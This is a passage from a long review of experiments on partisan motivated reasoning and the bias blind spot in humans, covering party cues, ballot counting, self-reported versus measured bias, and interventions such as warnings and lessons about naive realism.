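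The researchers analysed the answers with signal detection theory, which measures separately how well people tell true statements from false ones and how readily they accept statements of any kind. For example, someone who accepts 70% of true statements and 40% of false ones might start accepting 80% and 52% if she became readier to accept statements but no better at judging them. People were readier in this way to accept statements that flattered their team, even though the teams did not differ in what they knew beforehand.

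Differences in knowledge therefore cannot explain the bias in this experiment, but that does not prove that wishful thinking caused it. A person who has just read that she belongs with Spain may find it easier to think of good things about Spain, which would make flattering statements sound more plausible whether or not she hoped they were true. Some participants may also have guessed which answers the researchers expected from a member of Team Spain and given them.

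An invented team could influence belief either less or more than a real party does. People don't risk friendships by doubting that Spain has more Nobel laureates than Greece, and a loyalty a few minutes old is surely weaker than one that began in childhood, so real parties could have a larger effect. But most Americans know little about Spanish and Greek laureates, and a slight preference can decide the answer when people are close to guessing. A Democrat who has read a great deal about immigration has much more knowledge to set against a preference, so real parties could also have a smaller effect. The experiment shows that loyalty alone can bias judgement, but not how much of the bias in American politics comes from it.

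Stoetzer and Zimmermann (2024), in *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial*, also assigned a motive at random, in this case money. In a survey of 4,000 American adults, one group divided $20 between organisations that fight climate change, while a second group could keep the $20. Nearly half of the second group kept it, which gave them a reason to tell themselves that climate change was not their doing. Yet the second group was no more likely than the first to deny it. Wanting an excuse to keep $20 is a weak motive compared with party loyalty, so the result is little evidence about partisanship, but it does count against the idea that people simply believe whatever suits them.

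### The same fact as a supposition

It is hard to say how far a fact about the climate should change someone's opinion of climate policy. *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?* (Lilley and Wheaton, 2024) let people set the standard themselves. About 2,000 Americans first guessed a relevant figure on five of nine issues, such as how many of the past 20 years were among the hottest on record according to NASA (the answer is 19), or what percentage of the people shot and killed by police were black according to the *Washington Post* (26.4%). Some then gave their opinions, for example on whether the government should act against climate change even at a high cost. Others learned the true figure first. A third group said what they would think if the figure were 19, and if it were each of two other values, without learning which was correct.

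People in the third group described themselves as open-minded. The opinions they said they would hold if the true figure were correct differed clearly from those of people who had received no information. But people who actually learned the figure held almost the same opinions as the uninformed group. This gap between predicted and actual change was greatest when the fact did not suit the person's politics. It was statistically significant for five of the nine issues, though the sample for each issue was fairly small.

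This design allows for people who think a fact is irrelevant. If Ruth says that no figure on police shootings would change her mind about police funding, and none does, she counts as consistent. The design also reduces the problem of trust in sources, because both the guess and the fact concern what NASA or the newspaper reports, not what is true.

But people may be poor at predicting their own reactions. Showing them three different figures in turn also suggests that their answers ought to differ. Neither explanation obviously predicts a larger shortfall for unwelcome facts. However, Lilley and Wheaton called a fact unwelcome to a side if it lay further from that side's typical guess. People should therefore promise the largest change of opinion in response to unwelcome facts, which leaves them the most room to fall short. So the difference between welcome and unwelcome facts is weaker evidence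 of wishful reasoning than it first appears.

The third group later learned the true figures and gave their real opinions. They largely kept their word on the question they had already answered hypothetically, but on a closely related question about the same issue they fell short almost as much as people who had made no promise. For example, someone who had said that 19 hot years would convince him that climate change was happening might accept that it was happening but not that the government should act. A week later much of the shortfall had returned on the first question too, though it was still smaller than on the second. Lilley and Wheaton conclude that committing in advance works only for the exact question, and only while people remember the commitment.

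### Changing only the order

When someone updates correctly, the order in which evidence arrives makes no difference. Multiplying the odds by 3 and then by 1/2 gives the same answer as multiplying in the reverse order. Little and Nunnari used this rule to test for directional motives with realistic information, without having to decide how strong each piece was.

In their first study, Americans considered real ballot propositions that had supporters and opponents in both parties. They read reasons for or against the proposition and read about some of its supporters and opponents, whose party labels the researchers varied. Some people saw the endorsements first and others saw the reasons first. If loyalty makes people explain away arguments against their own side, an endorsement should have more influence when it comes first, because it can then affect how they read the arguments. The order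 made no difference, even for strong partisans, although endorsements changed voting intentions more than twice as much as a good reason did.

In the second study, which left out the parties, people argued for or against a proposition, with the side chosen at random. Some knew their side before they read the information and others learned it afterwards. Among those who learned it afterwards, people assigned to argue in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposition than people assigned to argue against it. Among those who knew from the start, the difference was nearly 12%. Both groups read the same information, so prior beliefs cannot account for the extra effect. Most likely, people who knew their side in advance noticed the information they could use to argue for it.

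The first study does not rule out that party loyalty distorts reasoning, because people who reconsidered the arguments after learning who backed the proposition would reach the same conclusion either way. Propositions with support in both parties are also less contentious than crime under Obama, which may be why Thaler found an effect and this study did not. Still, the second result fits a theory that the philosopher Daniel Williams proposed before the experiments. In *The case for partisan motivated reasoning* (Williams, 2023), he concedes that the usual replies to the prior-belief objection fail, but argues that party attachment motivates supporters to speak up for the party, so they come to think like its press secretaries. On that view, Ruth and Martin would reason worst during a quarrel and better when reading alone.

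In all these experiments, researchers choose the information people see, but in ordinary life people choose much of what they read. *Group Identity and Belief Formation* used tasks about the 2020 presidential election to study a representative American sample, and found partisan effects in the beliefs people started with, in their avoidance of sources from the other side, and in the weight they gave to new information. When researchers choose the information, they measure only the last of these effects.

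### Whether people believe their own answers

A Republican who tells a survey that unemployment rose under a Democratic president may believe it, or he may be cheering for his side. If he is cheering, his answer is weak evidence of how he reasons. In 2015 the political scientist John Bullock and colleagues tested this by paying people small sums for correct answers to factual questions on which the parties differ. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by more than half, and by about 80% when the researchers also paid people for admitting that they did not know. Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna reported in the same year that payment reduced partisan differences in answers about the economy. They concluded that ordinary surveys record a mixture of what partisans know and what they would like to be true.

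In four experiments by Steve Rathje and colleagues (2023), 3,364 Americans judged whether political headlines were true, and some earned money for correct answers. Paying for accuracy reduced partisan bias by about 30%, mainly because people became more willing to accept true headlines that suited the other party. People became less accurate at judging truth when the researchers instead paid them to pick out headlines their political allies would like.

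These results show that some partisan bias is not settled belief, but they do not show how payment reduces it. People may stop cheering for their side and report what they thought all along, or they may think harder and change their minds. They may also give the answer they expect fact-checkers to give, without believing it. About 70% of the bias in the headline experiments remained when participants were paid for accuracy. Thaler's participants could also earn a bonus for accurate answers, and they still favoured welcome messages.

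Zhang and Rand (2023), in *Sincere or motivated?*, found a case in which money did not help. Their 3,206 participants, half Democrats and half Republicans, rated the truth of ten non-political headlines, including one about a cardiologist who condemned the keto diet. They then saw a rating from either a Trump voter or a Biden voter and rated the headline again. The other person's rating always matched the average verdict of professional fact-checkers, so following it always paid. Some participants could earn up to a cent for the second rating and others up to $10.

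At the lower stakes, Democrats moved 69% less towards the advice when it came from a Trump voter, while Republicans treated the two kinds of adviser about equally. Offering a chance of winning $10 left the Democrats' gap as wide as before. It should have narrowed the gap if they had known that the Trump voters were competent and only disliked agreeing with them. At both levels of payment, Democrats also said that their own party was better at the task, though the two parties' first ratings were equally accurate. When participants learned that the other party had done better in 17 of 20 comparisons, they revised their opinion towards it by about 19 percentage points.

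Zhang and Rand conclude that the Democrats sincerely held a mistaken belief and did not bend their answers to avoid siding with opponents. They acknowledge that this conclusion depends on $10 being enough to outweigh any reluctance to side with opponents. Payment can also counter a motive that people are able to set aside when it becomes expensive, but people don't notice the kind of directional motive Kunda describes. A Democrat who has talked herself into thinking Trump voters are gullible would give the same answer for a cent or for $10, because she believes it is accurate.

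## Self-reports of bias set against measured bias

The blind-spot surveys can't show which people misjudge their own bias, and most of the experiments with identical evidence don't ask participants whether they noticed any bias in themselves. To show that someone's estimate of their own bias is wrong, researchers need to measure how much politics affected that person's judgement and ask the person to estimate the effect.

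### Crediting the policy

Geoffrey Cohen compared self-reported bias with measured bias in his experiments on party cues, *Party Over Policy* (2003). He recruited 48 liberal and 31 conservative students who felt strongly about welfare. Each read an invented newspaper report about one of two welfare policies. One gave a family with one child almost $800 a month, full medical insurance, food stamps and two years of college tuition. The other paid $250 a month, covered only part of the medical insurance and ended permanently after 18 months. The report also said that either 95% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans in the House of Representatives supported the policy, or the reverse.

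On a 7-point scale, liberals rated the policy 5.46 when Democrats backed it and 3.15 when Republicans did. Conservatives rated it 5.49 when Republicans backed it and 2.69 when Democrats did. Overall, neither group's support depended on whether the policy was generous or harsh. The students then rated how much various factors had contributed to their opinion, giving 5.71 to the details of the proposal, 5.88 to their own philosophy of government, and only 3.25 to "what the typical Democrat or Republican believes".

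The question was a little unfair, because people are judging the details of a policy and naturally put them first. Cohen therefore checked, in four further samples of 28 to 54 students, whether those who had read the parties' positions reported more party influence than those who had not. In one sample, students sealed their anonymous answers in envelopes, in case they were hiding the influence to avoid looking foolish. Cohen found no significant difference in any sample and concluded that the students were blind to the influence. But in all four samples, students who had read the parties' positions rated party influence about half a point higher (3.46 against 2.91, for example). Any one of these gaps could be chance, but four of similar size in the same direction suggest that the students were faintly aware of the influence and greatly underestimated it.

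In the last experiment, 49 liberal students read about a job training programme and wrote an editorial for or against it, which they believed would go to a policy institute. Without party information, 24% wrote against the programme, compared with 71% of those who had read that Democrats opposed it. So the party's position changed the side that about half of the students took. Cohen also asked the participants to explain the opinions of other students at their university.

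| Influence on the person's opinion | Themselves | Average Democrat | Average Republican |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details of the programme | 5.58 | 5.02 | 4.78 |
| Position of party lawmakers | 3.43 | 5.24 | 5.61 |

*Average ratings by all 49 students, from 1 (doesn't contribute at all) to 7 (contributes a great deal).*

The students knew that parties sway opinion but thought they were exceptions. Their editorials suggest why. Of those who had read that Democrats opposed the programme, 54% focused mainly on harsh features such as menial work, compared with 16% of the others. The party's position had changed what they thought the programme was. They were honest, and in a sense right, when they said they based their views on its details, because those details were their reasons. Introspection would have shown them these reasons, but not how the party's position had shaped them.

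These were small groups of undergraduates, and Cohen accepts that a party's position won't always outweigh a policy's content. A newer study by Ryan McKay and a colleague, described in the NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026), found that people relied less on party cues when they had clear information about the policy. Encouraging them to think harder about politics made no measurable difference.

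### A bias score for each person

Cohen's experiments compare groups, so they can't show which students were wrong about themselves. McKenna (2024), in *Self-Awareness Processes in Motivated Reasoning*, came closer by testing each person repeatedly with both welcome and unwelcome information. In the week before the 2022 American midterm elections, 378 Democrats and Republicans estimated each candidate's chance of winning in 14 races. After each estimate, they saw FiveThirtyEight's forecast and could revise their answer. A forecast counted as welcome if it was better for the participant's party than the participant had guessed. People revised their estimates by an average of 11.5 percentage points after welcome forecasts and 9.9 after unwelcome ones, a small but reliable difference.

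After each race, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much their political preferences had influenced the size of their revision. A person who could detect this influence should report more of it after moving a long way towards a welcome forecast or barely moving towards an unwelcome one. The ratings showed neither pattern. They averaged 2.59 whether the forecast was welcome or unwelcome and however far participants had moved, and a third of all answers were 1, "did not influence at all".

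An earlier study of 159 students used everyday events, such as getting an unexpected bill. The students moved 6.8 points after welcome news and 3.9 after unwelcome news, but with both kinds of news, they reported being more influenced the more they moved. McKenna suspects that they inferred influence from the size of the change, which would lead them to think they were least influenced when they resisted bad news.

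McKenna then showed the election answers to 281 new people, each of whom judged one earlier participant. These raters knew the participant's party and saw the first estimate, the forecast and the revision. They reported more political influence on the participants than the participants had reported on themselves (2.83 against 2.56). As expected, they reported more influence when a participant moved far towards good news or hardly at all towards bad news.

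This doesn't prove that the raters were right about any individual, because nobody knows how far a particular person should have moved, and moving a long way towards a respected forecast is often sensible. The raters were also told that political preferences might play a part whether someone moved a lot or very little, and the original participants were not. But the raters applied a reasonable rule to information the participants also had, and the participants did not apply that rule to themselves.

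### Counting ballots

Throwing out the other side's votes should be harder to overlook than a revision of a few points. In McKenna's next study, 384 Democrats and Republicans acted as election officials and decided whether to keep or discard 40 ballots, half for Donald Trump and half for Joe Biden. Twenty ballots had stray marks that made them debatable, ten were clearly valid and ten were clearly spoiled. On average, people discarded 3.4 of the other side's ten debatable ballots and 2.3 of their own side's ten. There were smaller gaps on the clear ballots too.

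After each decision, participants rated how much favouring a candidate had influenced it, and 82.8% of the answers were the minimum, "did not influence me". Most of these denials could be true. On average, people discarded about 1.6 more of the other side's 20 ballots than of their own side's 20. Politics might therefore have changed as few as 4% of the decisions, while participants admitted at least some influence on 17%.

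The decisions for which people denied any influence are more informative. Among these, Republicans discarded 45% of the Biden ballots and 41% of the Trump ballots, so some of their denials must have been wrong. Democrats discarded 39% of both, so as a group their denials were about right. The difference between the parties could be due to chance, and election fraud was a heated subject among Republicans at the time, so the results may not apply to the two parties in general.

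People who were more biased also admitted more influence. The number of extra ballots a person discarded accounted for about 24% of the variation in reported influence, a correlation of roughly 0.5. McKenna also showed the decisions to 384 outside raters, who saw more bias than the participants had admitted (2.00 against 1.41). But measured bias accounted for only about 5% of the variation in the raters' scores, so the participants' own reports were a better guide to which of them were more biased.

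This is more self-knowledge than one would expect from the introspection illusion, and it probably depends on the task. Someone who has just rejected several Biden ballots in a row can notice the pattern without any insight into his own mind. McKenna similarly suggests that the participants may have been interpreting their own behaviour as an observer would. In the forecasting task, participants had no such obvious pattern to notice.

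### What payment can and can't reveal

Participants may also have known they were favouring their side and refused to say so. Paying people for accuracy narrows partisan gaps on factual questions, so McKenna used money in a final study in which 392 people judged ten debatable ballots. For each ballot they made nine choices between two lottery tickets. One paid a cent for every 1% of participants who discarded that ballot. The other paid a fixed sum, which rose from 10 to 90 cents over the nine choices. Someone who thinks 41% of people will discard the ballot should choose the first ticket until the second offers 50 cents, so the point at which people switch shows what they expect others to do.

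Participants again discarded more of the other side's ballots than their own side's (1.46 out of 5, against 1.08), and about 80% of the influence ratings were again the lowest possible. On average they expected other people to discard about 38% of the ballots, whichever side the ballots favoured. But people who treated the other side more harshly were more likely to expect others to discard its ballots (r = 0.40). McKenna reads this as a sign that they were honest and thought the ballots deserved to be discarded.

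That is plausible for the decisions about ballots, but the evidence about the denials is weaker, because the tickets rewarded good guesses about other people and nobody earned anything for admitting bias. Someone who knew he was cheating for Trump could have guessed other people's decisions accurately, collected his money and still answered "did not influence me".

### Confidence in one's own side

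A fair-minded person could hold the objectivity illusion, so Michael Schwalbe, Cohen and colleagues tested whether people who hold it also tend to be biased. Stanford's *New study shows that partisanship trumps truth* describes the research, which used a 2020 sample of Americans matched to the census. Supporters and opponents of Trump judged invented news headlines, some of them outlandish, such as "Trump Beats Grandmaster Chess Champion". The researchers told participants the study was about memory and communication so that they would not guess its purpose.

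People on both sides believed false headlines that suited their view of Trump more than true ones that did not. The bias was stronger for true headlines than for false ones, so people were more inclined to reject unwelcome truths than to accept welcome falsehoods. Confidence that one's own side was more objective than the other was among the strongest predictors of bias, along with extreme views of Trump and a one-sided media diet.

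The three predictors probably overlap, so confidence may not cause the bias, and some of the measured bias may come from prior belief. Even so, people's certainty that their own side argues from facts is no evidence that they judge the news fairly. In this sample, people who felt more certain of this tended to judge the news less fairly.

Earlier findings were more encouraging. A 2021 review concluded that whether a headline was true mattered more than four times as much as whether it suited the reader's politics. Cohen attributes the difference to the earlier studies' methods. They used existing headlines, often showed the source, and told people what the research was about. The result may therefore depend a good deal on which headlines researchers choose.

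### Whether intelligence helps

The bias in the headline study appeared at every level of education and among people who did well on a reasoning test, but this does not settle whether clever people are better at knowing how biased they are. Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich examined that question in 2012, using standard biases of judgement such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. People who scored higher on measures of thinking ability and thinking style claimed to be less biased than others by a larger margin. But the margin people claimed had little to do with how they performed on tasks that elicit those biases.

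The New Yorker reported this under the headline "Why smart people are stupid". A reader objected on LessWrong, in *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, that the research does not show that smart people are more biased. West and his colleagues say that people with more cognitive ability are less prone to most such biases, but they found that ability does not shrink the blind spot. So a clever person who claims to be less biased than average may well be right about many biases, but the size of the advantage she claims is a poor guide to its actual size.

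Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015), in *Bias Blind Spot*, built a questionnaire to measure the size of a person's blind spot. It describes 14 biases, and a person's score is the mean rating they give the average American minus the mean rating they give themselves. Scores were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.80 between two tests eight days apart. Among 661 American online workers, the average score was about 1.5 points on a 7-point scale. Only one person rated themselves as more biased than the average American by a statistically significant margin.

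Smaller groups of the same workers also took tests of ability. If unskilled people are the least aware of their faults, people with bigger blind spots should do worse on these tests. If people who claim to be less biased than others are right, they should do better. Scopelliti and colleagues found little sign of either. The blind spot correlated at 0.10 with verbal scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test, and at -0.13 with mathematics scores. On puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong, people with bigger blind spots did slightly worse (-0.23), the reverse of the pattern that West and his colleagues had found. A hundred people also took a broad test of decision-making. On the parts that measured overconfidence, consistent judgements of risk and whether a problem's wording swayed people, the correlations were between 0.06 and 0.14, too small to distinguish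 from zero.

The link between intelligence and the blind spot is therefore weak, and its direction varies between studies. Mandel and colleagues found small positive correlations between the blind spot and reasoning, and they also found that the blind spot was a poor predictor of measured bias. These samples were too small to rule out a little real self-knowledge, however. If ability correlated at 0.2 with claiming to be unbiased and at -0.2 with actual bias, and nothing else connected the claim to the bias, the two would correlate at only -0.04, which a sample of 100 people is far too small to detect reliably.

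Knowledge of the subject may matter more than general intelligence, but Cohen found that it didn't protect against bias either. Liberal students who said they knew a lot about welfare followed their party as closely as those who said they knew little. West and Scopelliti's tests also don't cover politics, where an intelligent person has loyalties to defend, so they are indirect evidence about someone like Ruth.

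### People who know and approve

Most of this research assumes that people would be embarrassed to find that their wishes had shaped their beliefs. Corey Cusimano and Tania Lombrozo challenged that assumption in *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning* (2023). According to McKenna, their participants were more likely to believe claims that fitted their moral commitments, and felt more justified in believing them. They discounted evidence more when it was morally charged, and when asked, they were more likely to report that their concerns about the result had affected their judgement. Someone might say that she demands extra proof before believing anything discreditable about a persecuted group, and that a decent person should do so.

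Jettinghoff (2025), in *Believe What You Will*, found that most participants approved of letting some goal other than accuracy, whether social, emotional or especially moral, guide their beliefs about facts. In one set of studies, only participants who approved of social and emotional influences showed a self-serving bias. If that is right, many people don't need to hide their bias from themselves, because they see nothing wrong with it.

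This could explain part of what McKenna found, because the most biased ballot counters may have readily admitted the influence if they thought loyalty was a good reason. But his scale did not measure whether they approved of it. The explanation fits Cohen's students less well, because they denied that their party influenced them and thought it influenced other people. People may find it more respectable to follow their values than their party. They would then be open about their moral reasons without seeing how far their party had chosen those reasons.

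In two final experiments, Jettinghoff gave participants a moral motive for reaching one conclusion. Even those who had said that only evidence should decide factual questions became more willing to count an anecdote as evidence when it supported the conclusion they preferred. Political questions nearly always come with a moral motive, so a sincere commitment to following the evidence may protect people from bias least in politics, where they are most likely to invoke it.

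## Experiments that tell people about their bias

If people cannot find their own bias by looking inward, the obvious remedy is to tell them about it. Suppose Ruth reads a page on how political opinions go wrong. Afterwards she may admit that she is probably biased, judge Martin more generously, or read the next table about immigrants and crime more accurately, whatever it shows. Each can happen without the others. She could accept that she is biased in general and still think every one of her opinions is well supported, or listen to Martin more patiently and still misread his figures. Only the more accurate reading would mean that her reasoning had improved, and most of the experiments have measured other outcomes.

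### Admitting that one may be biased

Pointing out a bias to people who have just shown it achieves little. When Emily Pronin and colleagues told Stanford students about the better-than-average effect, most stood by their flattering ratings of themselves. Pronin and Matthew Kugler later tried teaching people about the weakness of introspection instead, because they had reason to think it was the obstacle. In two experiments that Pronin describes in *The Introspection Illusion*, participants reported their thoughts during a task that invites bias, and only 3 of 27 in one and 1 of 32 in the other showed any awareness that they might be biased. Observers who saw these reports mostly thought them sincere, but still judged the participants more biased than the participants judged themselves.

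Pronin and Kugler invited students to a study supposedly about understanding scientific writing. Some read an article, said to be from the journal *Science*, called "Unaware of Our Unawareness". It described classic experiments in which cues that people did not notice changed their behaviour, and explained why people miss such influences when they examine their own thoughts. Other students read an unrelated article. Then, in what they thought was a separate experiment, all the students rated how prone they were to various biases compared with their classmates. Those who had read the unrelated article rated themselves less biased than their classmates, as people usually do, but those who had read about introspection showed no such blind spot.

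Students in a class cannot, on average, be less biased than their classmates, so the lesson corrected a real mistake. However, a student who really was less biased than her classmates would have been right to keep saying so.

In *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior* (2007), Pronin and Kugler took the result as evidence that trust in introspection helps cause the blind spot. That fits badly with the very weak link that Mandel and colleagues found between the two. Alternatively, the article may have made bias easier for students to admit by presenting hidden influences as something that happens to everyone.

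Vitriol and Moskowitz (2021), in *Reducing defensive responding to implicit bias feedback*, tested that idea directly, though with racial rather than political bias. In four experiments, about 2,500 white Americans took the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair black and white faces with good and bad words. Most then read that the test had found an unconscious preference for white people, whatever their actual score. Before this feedback, some participants read that such bias is extremely common, does not come from deep-rooted bigotry, and is something people can control once they know about it. Everyone in the first experiment received the feedback, while the other three experiments included a group that received none.

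| Experiment | No verdict | Verdict only | Reassurance, then verdict | Extra bias admitted after reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 5.03 | 4.74 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 3.82 | 5.18 | 4.29 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 4.15 | 5.37 | 5.01 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 4.60 | 5.31 | 4.88 | 0.28 |

*The three middle columns show defensiveness, meaning how far people doubted the test's credibility, objectivity, validity and usefulness. The last column compares the two groups that received the verdict. All scales run from 1 to 7.*

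People who learned that they were biased became defensive about the test, and the reassurance reduced this defensiveness in every experiment. Reassured people also admitted slightly more bias each time, but only the increase in the second experiment was statistically significant. Vitriol and Moskowitz put more weight on a mediation analysis, in which the reassurance lowered defensiveness and less defensive people admitted more bias. As usual with such analyses, the causation could run the other way, since people who think they are biased have a reason to find the test credible.

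In the third experiment, it made little difference whether people read that bias is common, that they could control it, or both. In the fourth, only the full message reduced defensiveness reliably. Vitriol and Moskowitz worry that "everybody does it" may sound like permission, and they argue that such messages should also say that people widely reject bias.

The measure of defensiveness is awkward because participants who doubted their result were right. The researchers had invented the verdict and exaggerated how much scientists trust the test. The average real score did lean towards white people, though, so the verdict may have been close to the truth for many participants. The reassurance made people more willing to accept an accusation of bias, and it would presumably work just as well when the accusation is false.

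Vitriol and Moskowitz followed up with participants in the first two experiments about six months later. Of 648 people, 183 replied. Those who had read the reassurance admitted more bias than those who had received the verdict alone (4.00 against 3.56), but they no longer thought better of the test. One short text is unlikely to have an effect that grows for half a year, and the margin of error on the later gap (0.14 to 0.77 points) is wide enough that the effect may have stayed about the same size. Pronin and Kugler measured their effect only in the session in which students read the article.

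### Judging the other side more generously

The best-known attempt to get opposing sides of a conflict to listen to each other by teaching them about bias took place in Israel. *Overcoming the Barrier of Narrative Adherence in Conflicts* (Nasie, Bar-Tal and colleagues, 2014) reports three experiments, two with Jewish citizens of Israel and one with Palestinian citizens. Some participants read a neutral text. Others read a short description of naive realism as a human tendency to treat one's own view of the world as the only truth and to blame other people's disagreement on ignorance, irrationality or self-interest. The description ended by warning that people with this tendency see only one side of a question and "may miss opportunities for change and progress".

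According to later work by some of the same researchers, the text illustrated the bias with quarrels between married couples in one experiment and with Protestants and Catholics in Northern Ireland in another. It did not mention the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Participants then said how open they were to the other side's account of that conflict.

In the first two experiments, hawkish Jews and Palestinians, those who favoured a harder line towards the other side, reported more openness after reading about naive realism than after reading the neutral text. Dovish participants did not change. In the third experiment, with Jewish Israelis, hawks held more firmly to their own side's account to begin with, and after reading about the bias they were better than doves at recognising it in themselves. In *Can awareness of psychological biases foster intergroup understanding in intractable conflicts?*,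 Halperin, Nasie and Pliskin suggest that this recognition may explain why only the hawks changed.

This result is encouraging because interventions against prejudice often fail with the people who most need them. It also goes against what the introspection illusion predicts, since hawks had more of the bias and recognised it in themselves. Similarly, the most biased ballot counters in McKenna's experiment admitted the most influence. People may find it easier to recognise a description of themselves than to notice a bias as it happens.

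However, the study measured only what people said they were willing to do. Someone who has just read that closed-minded people miss chances for progress has an obvious reason to tell the researchers he is open to other views. This can't be the whole explanation, because doves read the same text and did not change, though they were already more open and had less room to move. To find out whether the hawks meant what they said, the researchers would have needed to check whether the hawks later read the other side's account or treated its evidence more fairly.

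López-Rodríguez and colleagues (2021), a team that included Eran Halperin, one of the Israeli researchers, tested the text in Almería, the Spanish province with the highest proportion of immigrants. They kept only the description of the bias and cut the part about its consequences for conflicts, because they thought any mention of a conflict might make people defensive. They then measured how much participants accepted the customs of Moroccan immigrants. One statement that participants rated, quoted in Nautilus, was "I feel irritated when Moroccans speak their language around me."

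In the first experiment, the 103 people who had read the text were more accepting than the 134 who had read nothing. In the second, the text increased acceptance by making people more open to other information about integration. The effect was stronger among people who were more prejudiced to begin with, which resembles the Israeli pattern. The third experiment suggested that the text made it harder for readers to maintain a flattering view of themselves, and that this partly explained why they became more accepting.

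The first of these experiments was loosely controlled. The group that read the text also had to write down its three main ideas and answer questions about it, while the comparison group did nothing. The researchers also excluded 14 people for reading too quickly or writing down invalid ideas. Only people who had received the text could be excluded for these reasons, which probably left that group more conscientious on average. Only 16% of the participants leaned to the right, and the researchers did not publish their plan in advance.

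Cuadrado, Lopez-Rodriguez and Brambilla (2022), in *Awareness of the psychological bias of naïve realism as a subtle strategy*, tested the idea again using ratings of Moroccan and Spanish women. Participants who read the text rated Moroccan women as more moral, sociable and competent than other participants did. They also rated Moroccan and Spanish women as equally honest and trustworthy, but the comparison group did not.

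The finding has appeared in two countries and for several outcomes, but the research teams overlap and no experiment independently replicates another. The two Spanish papers also concern immigrants, not political opponents, so Martin might come to feel warmer towards Moroccan families and still think that Ruth gets her opinions from propaganda.

### Following the party a little less

*Does Informing Partisans About Partisan Bias Reduce Partisan Bias?* (Ferrari, 2026) is the most direct test of whether a warning reduces partisan bias. It is a registered report, which means a journal reviewed the plan for the study before Ferrari had the results. He asked 798 American adults whether they supported eight policies. Four were familiar: a higher minimum wage, higher taxes on the rich, health care, and checks on gun owners. The other four were so obscure that hardly anyone could know the parties'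 positions, such as electronic filing for government agencies and more money for oceanography.

For each policy, participants were randomly assigned to read that Republicans in Congress supported it and Democrats opposed it, the reverse, or nothing about the parties. All participants read a request to think carefully and give their own opinion. Before the questions began, a randomly selected group also read a warning that politicians from their own party sometimes support policies that many of its voters would reject "if they had thought carefully about them", and that the same is true of the other party.

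Ferrari expected the result to depend on why people follow party cues. A warning that party labels can mislead should make voters rely on them less if they use the labels as a shortcut for working out what a policy contains, but it gives them no reason to stop if they follow the labels out of loyalty. He did not claim that the experiment could settle which explanation is right, because a warning could strengthen people's wish to be accurate without weakening their loyalty.

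A simple comparison of warned and unwarned people would not measure what the warning did to bias, because the warning might make people more cautious about every policy. Ferrari therefore compared two differences, a method called difference-in-differences:

effect of the warning on bias = (support with a party cue − support without one, among warned people) − (support with a party cue − support without one, among unwarned people)

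News that their party backed a policy raised support for it by 30.4 percentage points among unwarned Republicans and by 16.6 points among warned Republicans. The warning therefore reduced the effect by 13.8 points.

| Voters | Party said to support the policy | Effect of the cue without a warning | Change due to the warning | Margin of error on the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Democrats | +5.2 | +0.5 | −5.6 to +6.5 |
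| Democrats | Republicans | −20.2 | +6.0 | −0.8 to +12.9 |
| Republicans | Democrats | −26.0 | −4.0 | −15.1 to +7.2 |
| Republicans | Republicans | +30.4 | −13.8 | −24.9 to −2.6 |

*Percentage points of support for the policy, averaged over all eight. The warning reduced bias where the change has the opposite sign to the effect of the cue.*

The warning clearly weakened the cue only among Republicans who read that their own party supported the policy. Among Democrats who read that Republicans supported it, the warning reduced the cue's 20-point effect by 6 points, which could be chance. When voters read that Democrats supported the policy, the warning made no detectable difference in either party. With four comparisons, there is roughly a 6% chance that the strongest result would look this strong by luck alone.

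Ferrari suggests that Democrats who read that their own party was in favour had little bias for the warning to reduce, because 85% of Democrats already supported these policies without any cue. That does not explain why Republicans kept rejecting policies that Democrats supported, but the wording of the warning might. It said that politicians sometimes *support* things their voters would not want, and did not mention the things they oppose. A Republican could take this as a reason to look harder at a policy his party backs, but not to rethink one it opposes.

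The size of the effect on Republicans is also less certain than it looks. The regression's baseline is Democrats who saw no cue and no warning, so its figures for Republicans would usually be differences from Democrats. Ferrari reads them as the effects on Republicans themselves, which implies that 92% of unwarned Republicans supported these policies, including higher taxes on the rich, after reading that their party did. If the usual meaning applies, the cue raised Republican support by about 10 points, and the warning removed about 8 of them. The warning weakened the cue on either reading, but on the usual one the statistically significant result is a difference between the parties, which is weaker evidence that the warning affected Republicans.

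People who saw the warning were indeed less confident that they could tell what is in a policy from who endorses it. But the warning was about unreliable politicians and contained little about the reader's own thinking. Ruth could accept all of it and still believe that her wishes don't affect how she thinks. This may be why it worked as well as it did, since people can trust their party's congressmen a little less without thinking badly of themselves.

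Ferrari measured support for the policies only right after the warning. He asks other researchers to repeat the experiment with different warnings before anyone relies on the result. Following a party less is also not always an improvement, since the party's label can be good evidence about a policy.

An experiment on memory avoids this last problem because its questions have right answers. People can "remember" events they have only read about in invented news stories, especially when the story suits their politics. In *Drawing Participants Attention to Their Own Biases Reduces Formation of False Memories* (2025), 1,026 Democrats and Republicans saw true and false news items about American politics. Those who had first gone through a demonstration designed to show them their own bias reported fewer false memories than the others, particularly of stories that suited their side.

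The effect was somewhat stronger among people in whom the demonstration had worked, but it also appeared among people who had experienced no bias during it. So people did not need to see their own bias, and a general sense that they should be careful may explain much of the effect. Careful people claim to remember less of everything. If false memories that flatter one's side are the most common kind, extra caution will remove more of them than of any other kind, even if people are no better at telling true from false. This is a single study, but it is good evidence that a brief demonstration can reduce partisan errors that nobody would defend as reasonable.

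### Why knowing may not be enough

The 1980s American cartoon *G. I. Joe* ended each episode with a moral and the line "knowing is half the battle". Santos and Gendler (2014), in *Knowing is Half the Battle*, proposed that scientists should retire this idea, and the psychologist Laurie Santos returned to the subject in 2021 with Ariella Kristal. Visual illusions are the standard illustration of the problem. A person who has measured two lines and knows that they are equal still sees one as longer. Her knowledge can stop her from saying that the lines differ, but only because she could find the right answer by measuring, and political questions have no equivalent measurement.

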